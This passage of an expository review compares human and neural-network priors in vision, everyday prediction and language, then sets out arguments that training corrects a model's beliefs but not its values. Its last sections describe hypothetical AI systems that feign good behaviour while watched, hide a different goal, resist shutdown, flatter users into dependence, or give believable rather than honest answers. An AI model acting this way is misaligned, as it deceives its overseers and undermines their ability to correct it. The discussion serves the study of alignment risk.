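For many pairs of categories, people mistook one for the other slightly more often than the reverse. The networks showed this asymmetry in fewer pairs, but it was more than three times as strong, as if a network called 18 per cent of cats dogs and only 4 per cent of dogs cats. The networks' errors were also concentrated in a few categories, and their most common wrong answer changed more from one distortion to another than people's did. Caglar and colleagues attribute the human pattern to a sense of graded similarity between many categories, and the networks' pattern to reliance on a few dominant categories when a picture is unclear.

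Both kinds of robustness training in the table weakened the networks' confusions to below the human level, but the confusions still covered fewer pairs than people's did. These networks did not differ significantly from people on a single score that combines the two properties, even though the organisation of their errors did. They were also more accurate than people, which may explain part of the drop in strength, because fewer errors leave less room for strong confusions.

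The result about strength is more reliable than the one about the number of pairs. A pair counts as directional if the two shares differ at all, even because of a single mistake, so the count rises with the number of responses collected, and it was indeed lower for individual people than for all of them together. The result about strength also held for individuals. Each participant's average was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while the networks without the two successful kinds of robustness training ranged from 12.1 to 15.4.

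The difference persists in newer architectures. Caglar and colleagues tested 15 of them, including vision transformers, and every family had fewer but stronger directional confusions than people. This was true even of CLIP and other models that rank highest on error consistency. Compared with other networks, those models fail on more of the same pictures as people, but their wrong answers follow a different pattern from people's.

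### Judgments without a right answer

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least belongs with the others. Given a violin, an axe and an oak tree, one person may pick the tree because it is the only living thing, and another may pick the axe because it is mostly metal. The task has no correct answer, so a model cannot match people's choices just by being accurate. *THINGS*, a public dataset described in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), contains 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

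Researchers determine a network's choice by comparing the lists of numbers it computes for the three pictures. The two pictures with the most similar lists form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. Random choices would match the human ones a third of the time. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) report in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that the best achievable score is about 67 per cent, because people often disagree with each other.

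Across three datasets of human similarity judgments, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with people. The training data and the training objective (what the network learned to do with the data) had a much larger effect. Networks captured some human concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal or sports-related things. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, so a network that learns only from appearance has little basis for grouping them. A simple adjustment learned from one dataset improved agreement on the other two, which suggests that the networks already had much of the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do.

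### Learning a new category

Similarity judgments do not directly show what someone would learn from a few examples. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) gave people and networks new categories to learn. In one task, 91 people delivered pictures as gifts to two dinosaurs with opposite tastes and found out after each delivery whether they had chosen correctly. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the pictured object was. Each person saw 120 different pictures, so they could not succeed just by remembering earlier answers. In the other task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to collect rewards that depended on the same features.

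The researchers gave a simple learning program the representations of the pictures from each of 86 pretrained networks. The program received them in the same order in which a participant had seen the pictures, and predicted the answer for each new picture from those before it. The researchers then measured how well these predictions matched the participant's choices, right or wrong. This method tests the pretrained prior, and it comes closer to testing the resemblance claim than the recognition studies do, because within the task the person and the model learn from the same examples.

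Almost all the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Several of them predicted the choices better than the features that determined the right answers did. To do that, a model must capture something about people's mistakes as well as their successes.

CLIP models also have unusually large training sets, so Demircan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same 15 million images. Networks that learned to match the images with captions always predicted people better than networks that learned from the images alone. Captions add information, so this comparison does not completely separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. Networks that other researchers had adapted to be more human-like did not consistently predict people better than the originals.

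Larger networks predicted people's choices better (a correlation of 0.48), as did networks trained on more images (0.52). This conflicts with the odd-one-out results, where size made almost no difference. But in a collection of publicly available models, CLIP models have the largest training sets and also learn from captions, so the effects of size, data and captions are hard to separate.

### Whether scale brings models closer

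The best-controlled evidence that scale helps comes from Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained over 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary the number of weights and the amount of data separately. One of their tests compared each network's confusions on 240 images with those of primates. Agreement kept rising with training compute and followed the curve

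agreement = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

where C is the number of calculations used in training, in units of ten trillion. The curve approaches 1, a perfect match, so Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling up current methods might be enough to match how people recognise basic objects. It would be slow, however. With an exponent of 0.06, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute. The test is also different from κ, because it uses responses combined over participants. CORnet-S had done well on an earlier analysis of this kind, yet its κ with individual people was only 0.066.

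Some evidence from multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, also points towards convergence. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) examined a decade of models that describe scenes. Of the five error types studied, only one was still significant in the multimodal language models: they sometimes based their descriptions on different parts of the image than people did. Errors of this type also had the least effect on how much a description differed from a human one.

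Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that newer models were more accurate than older ones, but their mistakes were no more like people's. They argue that older tests using distorted images have become too easy for models trained on pictures from the web, where blur and noise are common. They therefore invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photo from tiles that are themselves small photos, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on three of the distortions and about equally accurate on the other three. But κ between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older networks.

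Part of this may be due to the measure, because κ is limited when a model is much more accurate than people. Li and colleagues think the models also use different cues, probably including the background. If those cues hold outside the test photos, the models are like the invented network that recognised poisonous mushrooms by their gills. But the test photos came from ImageNet, and many of the models had trained on other ImageNet photos, so some of the cues may be quirks of how people gathered the collection.

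There is also evidence that models are becoming less like people. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of networks with recordings from a part of the monkey brain that responds to objects. In one set of recordings, more accurate networks predicted the brain's responses better up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, but worse above that level. In another set, EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, predicted the responses no better than a small network from 2019.

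Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared which parts of a photo people and networks used. People had marked the parts they considered useful for recognising the object, and the researchers estimated which pixels most affected each network's decision. The closest match was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which accounted for about half the variation in what people marked. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks, as they made more use of backgrounds and even watermarks. This method estimates what a network uses indirectly, but unlike κ, it compares the evidence behind decisions.

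*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger transformers matched human judgments of distorted images less closely, as did transformers trained more times on each image. Methods that usually help networks generalize, such as training on altered copies of the images, also reduced the agreement with human judgments.

The most recent large comparison, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), tested over 600 models against eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. In all eight, agreement rose with more training and then levelled off instead. The researchers fitted curves that can only rise towards a limit, so the curves would not show a small decline at the top. However, larger models left out of the fitting also followed them. Architecture mattered most when training data were scarce. CORnet-S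 did well after little training while transformers lagged, but with more data transformers caught up and could overtake it. This is what we would expect if the untrained prior matters less as a network learns more.

The cause of the reversal that Linsley and colleagues found is unclear. They compared existing networks, which differ in many ways besides size, so their comparison does not show that size caused it. Among the more accurate networks, the number of weights, the type of architecture and the diversity of the training data did not explain which were further from the brain recordings.

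*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* tests whether the training objective alone affects how closely networks resemble people. The researchers kept the architecture, size and data the same, and varied the balance between learning to label images and learning what images look like. They compared the networks with people on six tests, including error consistency and which parts of a photo matter for recognition. On every test, a network trained on a mixture of the two objectives matched people most closely. The experiment used one fairly small kind of network, so it does not show how much the right mixture would help a large one.

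## Human priors, and whether language models share them

All these comparisons use human judgment as the standard, whether or not it is correct. If people's priors fitted the world perfectly, this would hardly matter, because a network that generalized as people do would also be right about the world. The more often people's expectations are wrong, the more it matters whether a network's priors fit the world or resemble human intuitions.

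### How well people's expectations fit the world

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates for quick guesses about everyday quantities. They asked, for example, how much a film would earn in total if it had taken 10 million dollars so far, how long an 18-year-old man would live, and how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was line 5. Each student answered one question on each of five subjects, and the number in each question varied between students.

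A single number is very little evidence, so a good answer depends heavily on the prior. By Bayes' rule,

P(total | amount so far) ∝ P(amount so far | total) × P(total)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers assumed that a chance meeting with a man is no likelier at one age than at any other he lives through, which makes the likelihood 1/total for every total above his current age. For the prior, P(total), they used real records, such as life tables and the takings of 5,302 films. Their best guess was the median of the resulting distribution, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

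The best way to guess depends on the shape of the prior. Lifespans cluster around 75 years, so 75 is a reasonable guess for the age at which a man of 18 or 39 will die, while for a man of 96 the best guess is slightly above 96. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, so the best guess for a film's total earnings is a fixed multiple, about 1.5, of what it has earned so far. Applied to lifespans, the same multiple would predict that a ten-year-old girl will die at 15. For terms in the US House of Representatives, the best guess is the time already served plus a fixed number of years.

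The students' median guesses were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for lifespans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the House. They were also close for the baking times of cakes, which follow no simple distribution. The researchers did not adjust the Bayesian predictions to match the students' answers. But only about 25 to 40 students answered each version of a question. A group's median can also be accurate even when many members know little, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

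The students did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. Their guesses followed the right pattern, adding a roughly constant number of years, but the number was too large. For this distribution the best guess is

years so far + β × ln 2

where β sets the typical length of a reign. Historical records give a β of 9.34. When the researchers asked another group of students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which implies a β of 17.9. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the records therefore suggest a total of about 17 years, and the students' beliefs suggest about 23.

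The researchers could not use two other questions to test whether people's priors match the world. When the students predicted how long a marriage would last, 52 per cent answered "forever", which is close to the real share of marriages that don't end in divorce but makes the median answer useless. Experts disagree about the true distribution of time spent on hold on the telephone, so for that question the researchers inferred the prior that best explained the answers.

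Familiarity does not guarantee an accurate prior. According to the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus*, people who knew a public transport system tended to underestimate figures about its buses, while Australians overestimated such figures for Beijing. People also watch objects move all their lives, yet many expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, although it travels in a straight line. Marcus and Davis (2013) question the general view that the mind performs near-optimal probabilistic inference. The choice of task matters, since a researcher who asked only about lifespans would reach the opposite conclusion from one who asked only about curved tubes.

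A prior that perfectly matches past frequencies might still not be ideal. *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?* points out that traditional Bayesian philosophy has no place for a "true" prior, because it treats a probability as a degree of belief and not as a property of the world. In practice, a learner also sees only a sample. Someone who had met twenty huskies, all on snow, and tuned their prior exactly to that experience would give a husky on grass a probability of zero. When the environment is uncertain, a learner does better with a simpler and more spread-out prior than the one its experience suggests. Accurate guesses about films and cakes therefore don't guarantee good guesses in new kinds of situation.

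### Reading a prior off a chain of answers

Psychologists measure priors like these with a method called iterated learning, in which each answer helps to generate the next question. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts it to GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 reads that a man is 40 and predicts that he will live to 78. A program draws a random age between 1 and 78, say 23, and asks GPT-4 in a fresh prompt about a man of 23. GPT-4's new prediction sets the range for the next random age, and so on. Each prompt contains so little information that the influence of the starting age soon fades, and the predictions come to reflect the model's own expectation about lifespans.

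If the predicted lifespans in some round already follow the prior, P(total), drawing an age for each one gives pairs of ages and lifespans with probability P(total) × P(age | total). The model is then given only the age and draws a new lifespan from P(total | age). This leaves the overall distribution of lifespans unchanged, so a chain that has reached the prior stays there. Under mild conditions, chains that start elsewhere converge on it. The argument assumes that the model combines prior and evidence according to Bayes' rule and samples its answers instead of always giving the best one.

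Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each of six everyday quantities. Earlier researchers had run the same procedure with people, but the human results were available only as published graphs, so Zhu and Griffiths compared the two by eye. The most common values in GPT-4's final answers matched the human ones. The full distributions sometimes differed, most of all for the pharaohs, where GPT-4's answers were more realistic than people's.

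Of the six quantities, the length of pharaohs' reigns is the most informative because it is the only one the students in 2006 misjudged. On the other five, a model that had learned the facts would give much the same answers as one that had learned human expectations. For the pharaohs, GPT-4's prior fitted the world better and resembled people's less. However, this result comes from only one quantity and one model.

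GPT-4's expectations about cause and effect also looked like people's. To check that the chains had found the prior GPT-4 uses, Zhu and Griffiths put that prior into a Bayesian model and predicted GPT-4's other causal judgments. For causes that promote an effect, the predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.86. A prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely did almost as well, at 0.85, so the check is weak.

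The most surprising result was about coins. GPT-4 was given the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in another 100. A program used that prediction to simulate the next ten flips, and the process repeated. Most of these chains ended near all heads or all tails. Chains of human answers show a similar pattern, but it would be odd for a model's prior to treat most coins as completely biased.

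Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no prior can produce this result. A model that simply repeats the proportion it sees would predict 60 heads in 100 after seeing 6 in 10. The next ten flips, simulated at that rate, may by chance contain 7 heads, and the ten after that 8. Once a run contains ten heads, the model predicts 100 out of 100, and every later run is all heads. The same happens with tails. Every chain eventually gets stuck at one extreme, and the share of chains stuck at heads equals the proportion of heads at the start.

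Their remedy is to start chains from different places. If the chains reflect a real prior, they should all end with the same distribution. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, with answers centred on fair coins. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its result on coins is in doubt but not refuted. On lifespans, every model they tested passed. A model that picked only the most likely value given the evidence would predict that each man was about to die, and no model did. The method therefore seems sound for at least one of the everyday quantities, though all these models are old.

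The most recent application, *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026), used the Trust Game to test how trustworthy 20 models expect players to be. In this game, one player sends some money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to give back. The researchers showed each model five past exchanges and asked it to predict what share the next player would return. They then used the prediction to generate five new exchanges for the next step of the chain. They ran 270 chains per model from nine starting points, and the chains converged, so these results are less open to Cui and Yu's objection.

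People in such experiments return 37 per cent on average. GPT-4.1's prior came closest to the human figures, while newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that people would return less. Models that followed instructions better, or that users preferred in blind comparisons, did not match the human figures more closely.

Yan and colleagues describe this as a comparison with human priors, but the human data show what players returned, not what people expected them to return. The experiment therefore tests whether a model's prior fits the world, in this case human behaviour. If people are too trusting or too cynical about each other, as they may well be, a model that shared their expectations would do worse on this test.

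### Languages that people could not learn

A model can learn the true values of everyday quantities from text, but the rules of grammar have no standard outside the people who speak the language. Noam Chomsky has long argued that children learn to speak so quickly because they are born with expectations about what a grammar can be. For example, grammatical rules apply to phrases, and no known language has a rule that depends on counting words. Linguists call languages that break such constraints "impossible". In 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, these programs lack a basic human prior.

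To test this, researchers scramble a large text collection according to a fixed rule, train identical networks from scratch on the original and the scrambled version, and compare how well each predicts the next word. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues reported that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, learned English more easily than scrambled versions of it. In 2025, two studies extended the test to other languages and reached different conclusions.

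*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) compared real and scrambled versions of the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11 of them, GPT-2 predicted the real language better than every scrambled version at every check during training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring words made prediction slightly easier, but the difference was not significant. In a few languages, the gap between real and scrambled versions shrank as training went on.

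Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six kinds of scrambling. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what coin flips would give. The results depended on the rule, as these three show:

| Rule | "The dog chased a cat" becomes | Languages in which the real version was easier |
|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | dog The a chased cat | 8 of 9 |
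| Reverse the sentence | cat a chased dog The | 2 of 9 |
| Swap the first and third words | chased dog The a cat | 2 of 9 |

Both studies used GPT-2, and both tested reversed sentences and swapped neighbours, so the model and the rules do not explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues split each language's text into units with a method developed for that language, and raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Ziv and colleagues split all text at the spaces and used no warm-up. Ziv and colleagues accept that these choices could change the results, but argue that a sound measure of how learnable a language is should not be so sensitive to them. If these choices can erase the model's preference, that preference must be weak.

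Both studies found that GPT-2 does not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Russian, Turkish and Arabic, all of which children learn, were harder for it than English with the words shuffled in blocks of three.

Yang and colleagues also tested word orders within noun phrases, such as "these three old houses". Some possible orders do not occur in any known language. GPT-2 did not predict the next word more accurately for the orders that do occur, but it did perform better on them in a separate generalization test. The generalization test comes closer to measuring a prior because it concerns cases the training data did not cover.

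Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's final error was about twice as high on reversed text as on ordinary text, but with only one training run per condition. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) observes that the hardest languages in these studies usually disrupt the relations between nearby words. This suggests that networks learn a language more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) finds that larger models learn impossible languages better than smaller ones and become less sensitive to syntax. Any preference small networks have for real languages may therefore fade as networks grow.

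### Hard limits or soft preferences

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think the experiments support Chomsky. In their view, the impossible languages that networks find hard are just more random or more complex. One standard scrambling rule uses a different fixed word order for each sentence length, so a network has to learn many arbitrary languages at once, and any learner would struggle. They add that a network's failures are unsurprising, because the No Free Lunch theorems guarantee that it will do badly on some languages. They consider its successes stronger evidence, because a learner with human constraints should not be able to learn reversed sentences almost as well as ordinary ones.

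They also point out that language models need many orders of magnitude more words than a child hears. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) attributes this to the child's expectations, which are broad enough to allow any human language but narrow enough that the child can learn one. It proposes giving networks a similar prior before they see any language.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, whose earlier article Bowers and Mitchell were criticising, argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that neural networks have soft priors. A network can learn almost anything, but it learns some things more readily. They argue that some of these preferences suit human language, such as the preference for keeping related words close together, but they do not claim that models share all human biases. Such preferences may help with many other tasks, so they need not be specific to language.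 Futrell and Mahowald also note that every impossible language in the 2024 study, which they co-authored, was harder for GPT-2 than English. This is consistent with Bowers and Mitchell's point that several were only slightly harder.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a model has to do to count as human-like. Bowers and Mitchell think it should fail where people would fail. Futrell and Mahowald think it can be informative if some of its preferences are in the same direction as people's, and they doubt that people meet the stricter standard. They cite a 2003 experiment in which participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

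That experiment shows that nobody in this debate has properly measured human priors. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) notes that raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical, and that adults in experiments are influenced by the languages they already know. The vision studies could compare a network's errors with those of people who had seen the same pictures, but for language the main evidence about people is that certain languages do not exist. Kallini and Potts therefore propose using models as research tools. For instance, researchers could restrict a network's memory for earlier words, which is nearly perfect in current models, and see whether its preferences move closer to the patterns of real languages.

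The absence of a language is also weaker evidence than it seems that people can't learn it, because a slight preference can grow as each generation learns from the last. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". The simple quantifiers of human languages tend to be monotone. For example, "at least three dogs are barking" stays true if more dogs join, whereas "an even number of dogs are barking" may become false. The researchers gave ten small networks randomly generated quantifiers and had each generation of networks teach the next for 300 generations. The networks had only a modest bias towards monotone quantifiers, but the process magnified it. If human languages developed in a similar way, people may be able to learn many languages that nobody speaks.

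These experiments mostly concern the untrained prior. Large pretrained models raise a different difficulty, similar to the reversal Linsley and colleagues found in vision. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that models at first match human data on language comprehension more closely as they get better at predicting words, but argues that the best models now predict words too well to be good models of human readers.

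### Naming new things

Children also have expectations about what words mean. When two- and three-year-olds are told that an unfamiliar object is a "blicket", they usually apply the word to other objects of the same shape, and not to those of the same size or texture. They seem to acquire this habit partly from experience. In a 2002 study, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape, and afterwards they also relied on shape when learning names for new objects. They had learned something about categories in general as well as about the particular ones they were taught. Psychologists call such a generalization about generalizations an "overhypothesis".

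*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small language models can do the same. The training text consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the made-up adjectives stood for a shape, a colour and a texture. For each of the 32 nouns, the objects it named all had the same shape but varied in colour and texture. An ideal Bayesian learner given this text inferred that objects in the same category share a shape, so the text contained enough information to support that inference.

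After training, every model could pick the right shape word for every noun it knew. For new nouns, the models chose between two shape words and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Cacioli interprets this as a failure to form the general rule, but no learner could have done better on this test. Even a child who had learned the rule perfectly would know only that all zulls share a shape, and would have to guess which one.

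In a second, fairer test, the models first read one sentence about a new noun, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then completed another sentence about a zull. A learner with the rule should expect "sallo", the shape word. The correct word rose in the models' rankings from an average position of 5.65 to 4.28, but it rose almost as far, to 4.33, when the second sentence was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a word they had just read, without connecting it to the zull.

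Another experiment suggests why. In one version of the training text, some nouns had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, and they appeared in a different kind of sentence. The models chose the right word for these nouns at least 98 per cent of the time when given the usual sentence pattern, but at most 24 per cent when given only the noun. They had learned which kind of word fits which slot in a sentence, a shortcut that worked throughout training.

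The models may also have failed partly because they could not distinguish a zull from any other unfamiliar thing, which a child can do by looking. The new nouns had never appeared in training, so the numbers representing them were still at their starting values, and the nouns all produced practically the same activity inside the network. When Cacioli replaced these numbers with those of familiar nouns, the activity again differed from one noun to another.

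The largest of these models had 26 million weights, and the text was far more repetitive than ordinary language, which makes models more likely to learn shortcuts. Cacioli saw no improvement with size, but the range of sizes was narrow. In the experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, models often relied on superficial cues after a little pretraining and moved towards linguistic rules only after much more. The naming study shows that small networks trained on very regular text do not automatically acquire a child's habit of generalizing. It leaves open whether large language models acquire that habit from the variety of human writing.

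## Why evidence corrects beliefs but not values

The main reason to think that a prior's resemblance to human intuitions matters more for values than for facts is that evidence can correct factual mistakes. The students who overestimated how long pharaohs reigned could have found their mistake in a list of Egyptian kings, but no similar record would correct a model that had learned slightly different values from the ones its developers intended.

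### The argument in steps

1. Training leaves several patterns open, both about how the world works and about what to aim for. The prior settles which of them a model learns.
2. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, and a model that keeps acting in the world will see some of them fail.
3. Each failure is evidence against the belief, so a learner whose prior gives the truth even a small chance will usually reach it in the end.
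4. A wrong value leads to no wrong predictions. A model that wants to please people can predict the world just as well as one that wants to help them.
5. Only people's feedback can favour the intended value over its rivals. It can do so only where the two lead to different behaviour and the people giving feedback judge that behaviour correctly.
6. When the feedback ends, the model keeps whichever value the prior and the feedback have left it with.

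Suppose a correct hypothesis about the world starts at odds of 1:9 against its only rival, and the model then makes two observations that are each ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true:

1:9 → 10:9 → 100:9

Suppose each observation is ten times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Two such observations raise the probability of the hypothesis from 10 per cent to 53 per cent and then to 92 per cent. A much worse prior only delays this. If the prior odds are one to a million, six such observations make the odds even, and eight make them 100:1.

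Now suppose the odds that training produces a model with the intended value start at 1:9, or about one run in ten. What the model observes in the world is equally likely whichever value is the intended one, so each observation multiplies the odds by 1, and they stay at 1:9 however many observations the model makes. A training example in which the helpful response differs from the pleasing one could raise them to 10:9, as a labelled photo of a husky on grass would in the earlier example, but a person has to supply it.

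Step 2 needs a qualification, because evidence corrects a wrong belief only if the belief leads to wrong predictions about what the learner observes. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law, and its training did not penalize this failure.

### Why capability might outrun values

The best-known version of the argument is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. If a network forms its beliefs in a faulty way, it makes errors in training, and training then corrects the fault. Factual questions have something close to a single answer, so this process pushes very different learners towards it. There is no such answer to the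 question of which goal to have, and many goals are stable, meaning that a system that has one and reflects on it will find no reason to give it up. Nothing corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training case but departs from it elsewhere.

Feedback can also favor the wrong value. Yudkowsky notes that the people who rate a model's answers make systematic errors, and that a model that learns to predict their ratings learns those errors too. Suppose raters reward a flattering answer that a model with the intended value would be ten times less likely to give than a model without it. The odds of the intended value then fall from 1:9 to 1:90. As with the surgical ink in the photos of skin lesions, a better prior would have to outweigh the data.

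Nate Soares, also at MIRI, made the related argument in 2022 that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons are useful for almost any task. He compares this to a well that AI systems slide into from many directions. But the well does not determine which goal a system uses its abilities for, and he argues that no similar well draws that goal towards what people want.

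Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let its operators shut it down. If it later becomes far more capable, Soares expects the first lesson to hold, because clear thinking helps with any goal, and the second to fail, because being shut down gets in the way of most goals.

Both writers cite human evolution as their main evidence. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet it produced people who could fly to the Moon and invented contraception. Few people want to stop enjoying food and calculate reproductive success instead, even though they now understand the theory. This is a single case, and Soares accepts that developers can foresee problems and adjust their methods, which natural selection could not do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), which reviews this debate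 and the opposing view that values generalize well, argues that evolution is not a great analogy for AI development. However, the six steps do not depend on the analogy or on Soares's forecast that capabilities will improve suddenly.

Language models answer moral questions well, but Soares does not find this reassuring, because a model can know what people value without sharing those values. That knowledge is a belief, which evidence can correct. Good behaviour in present models is therefore weak evidence on this view, and Soares admits that this makes the argument hard to test. Sceptics may see no convincing sign of the problem until it is too late, so the case has to rest mostly on its logic. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind. So could AI systems that passed certain capability thresholds without the predicted failure, though Soares cannot yet say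 what those thresholds are.

### Errors that correct themselves

By 2026, the argument also covered what a capable model does with its own flaws. Suppose the answers to logarithm problems in a model's training data nearly always began with 2. The model learns to calculate logarithms but also develops a bias towards 2 as the first digit. Later, while modelling a suspension bridge in a storm, it needs the base-10 logarithm of 30, which is about 1.48, and writes 2.48. Converting this back gives about 300 instead of 30, and the simulated bridge behaves absurdly. The model looks for the error, finds it and ignores its bias the next time. No trainer has to intervene, because a model needs correct calculations to achieve almost any goal.

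Suppose instead that developers train a model to be nice, but raters also reward flattery. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice the second desire, but it can judge that desire only by what it already wants, which includes people's dependence. It might give up the desire, give up niceness instead, or merge the two into something new. No observation would show which of these changes is the correction.

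People likewise try to correct some of their inherited traits but not others. A rush of adrenaline helped their ancestors escape tigers but makes it harder to pass a maths exam, so people who want to pass try to stay calm. The desire for sex no longer leads to children as reliably, but people do not generally try to correct it for that reason.

Mistakes in training data also affect beliefs and values differently. If developers accidentally train a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model still becomes more knowledgeable, but a mistake in the data meant to teach a value gives it a different value.

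### Whether feedback closes the gap

Critics reply that training corrects values the same way it corrects beliefs. Developers decide what to reward, and if half of the training examples concern good behaviour, training penalises errors about behaviour as much as errors about facts. Feedback can also refine a crude value. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will receive a lower reward for telling the truth when its raters think a lie would save a life.

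This is correct for the cases the examples cover, and step 5 allows for it, but the dispute is about cases they don't cover. A model that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and believes that the best way to do so for now is to behave as its trainers want, would earn the same marks as a model with the intended goal. Training may not produce such models, but the marks could not reveal them if it did. There is also less pressure to complete a set of values than a set of skills, because a model that lacks half the skills it needs has a reason to acquire them, while a model that lacks half the intended values has no reason of its own to want them.

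Wrong values can still have consequences for a model after training, because people may retrain it or switch it off if they dislike what it does. This gives the model an incentive to behave well while people are watching, but not to change its values. If people do retrain it, they are still supervising it, and the odds that it has the wrong values can still change. The argument is therefore strongest for models whose behaviour people can no longer judge.

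Evidence would correct values as well as beliefs in a model whose goal was to have the values its developers intended. For that model, whether they meant "help" or "please" would be a question of fact, and what they write and how they react would be evidence about it. The odds could shift from 1:9 to 100:9, as they did for the hypothesis about the world. But training would first have to instil this goal, and it could instil a competing one instead, such as doing whatever the developers will approve of.

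### Questions that nobody can check

Even a model with the right values would need accurate answers to some difficult questions. Christiano argued in 2020 that a poor prior on these questions could be a particular threat to safety, because it may not hold back helpful and harmful AI systems equally, even though both would presumably be neural networks.

Christiano describes a model trained to predict what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can compare its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model probably has to represent what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check a claim about her thoughts in the same way. Suppose its developers now train it to answer the question "Is Alice happy?" The model could learn to report its best estimate or to give the answer that the questioner will find most believable. Both policies give correct answers wherever people can check them,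 and plausible answers elsewhere, so feedback does not distinguish between them.

The prior then determines which policy the model learns, and it may well favour the wrong one. To report its estimate, the model needs some way of turning its internal picture of Alice into words. Giving the most believable answer may be simpler, because the model only has to substitute a question it can already answer, namely what would satisfy the person asking.

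This matters more for some goals than for others. An AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has to predict which plans lead to paperclips, which is fairly easy to check. A system whose goal is for people to flourish has to assess whether a plan would leave them in a good position, including whether someone is manipulating them and which resources will turn out to matter. Christiano compares relying on checkable measures to running a company entirely by tests of easily measured results. The company would use up everything it did not measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. If helpful systems depended on such measures and harmful ones did not, the harmful ones could outcompete them for resources. This danger arises if even one ambitious goal can be pursued without reliable answers to the questions that helping people depends on.

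Christiano also worries about what happens when a learner with a poor prior finds a better one. In a programming language so clumsy that every character had to appear ten times, a program that should take 1,000 characters would take 10,000. A 200-character translator for a sensible language would take 2,000 characters, and the program could then be written in that language in 1,000, for a total of 3,000. A learner that searches for short descriptions would therefore find a description of the world that includes the translator.

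In the same way, a network trained to predict might first learn a better method of prediction, and the simplest one might be an agent that is trying to predict well. Many goals would give an agent a reason to predict well while people check its answers, but an agent with the wrong goal has no reason to keep predicting well once nobody can check. Christiano regards this as a serious obstacle in theory but is unsure how much it matters in practice. He proposes to avoid it by giving the system a better prior from the start.

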